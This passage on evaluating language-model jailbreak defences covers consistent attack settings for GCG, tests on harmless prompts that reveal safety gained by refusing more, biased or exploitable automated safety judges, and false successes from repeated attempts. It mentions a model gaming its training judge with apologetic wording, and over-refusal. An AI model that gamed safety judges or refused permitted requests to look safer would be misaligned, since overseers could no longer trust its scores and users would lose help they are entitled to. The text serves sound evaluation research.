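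Evaluators should test both models with the same version of each attack and the same number of attempts. In Beyer and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on small differences in formatting, filtering and numerical precision, even when every version included a system prompt.

Testing a model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones shows whether it became safer by refusing more. These tests also need to be large. Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest. They estimated from a published chart that o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless questions and Claude answered 222, a 4-percentage-point difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Larger tests are practical because each prompt needs only one response. The CoCoNot dataset, for example, has 1,306 harmless prompts of this kind.

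Scoring the model with a different judge from the one used in training shows whether it has learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced this sensitivity but didn't remove it. Fine-tuning on refusals could teach a model to apologize more, which might improve its score without making its answers safer.

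A judge can be biased towards one model even if it wasn't used in training. An automated judge rated 274 (88%) of o1's responses to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts as safe, and 247 (79%) of Claude's, a significant difference (p = 0.004). When people judged the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues compared two automated judges on 5.3 million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

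Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly judges 1% of safe responses harmful, an attack with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly sent unaltered harmful requests to a model and measured a 100% success rate when the check looked only for refusal phrases. A stricter evaluation by a language model gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. This would expose a large bias, but even if reviewers found no errors in 100 randomly chosen responses, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 3%.
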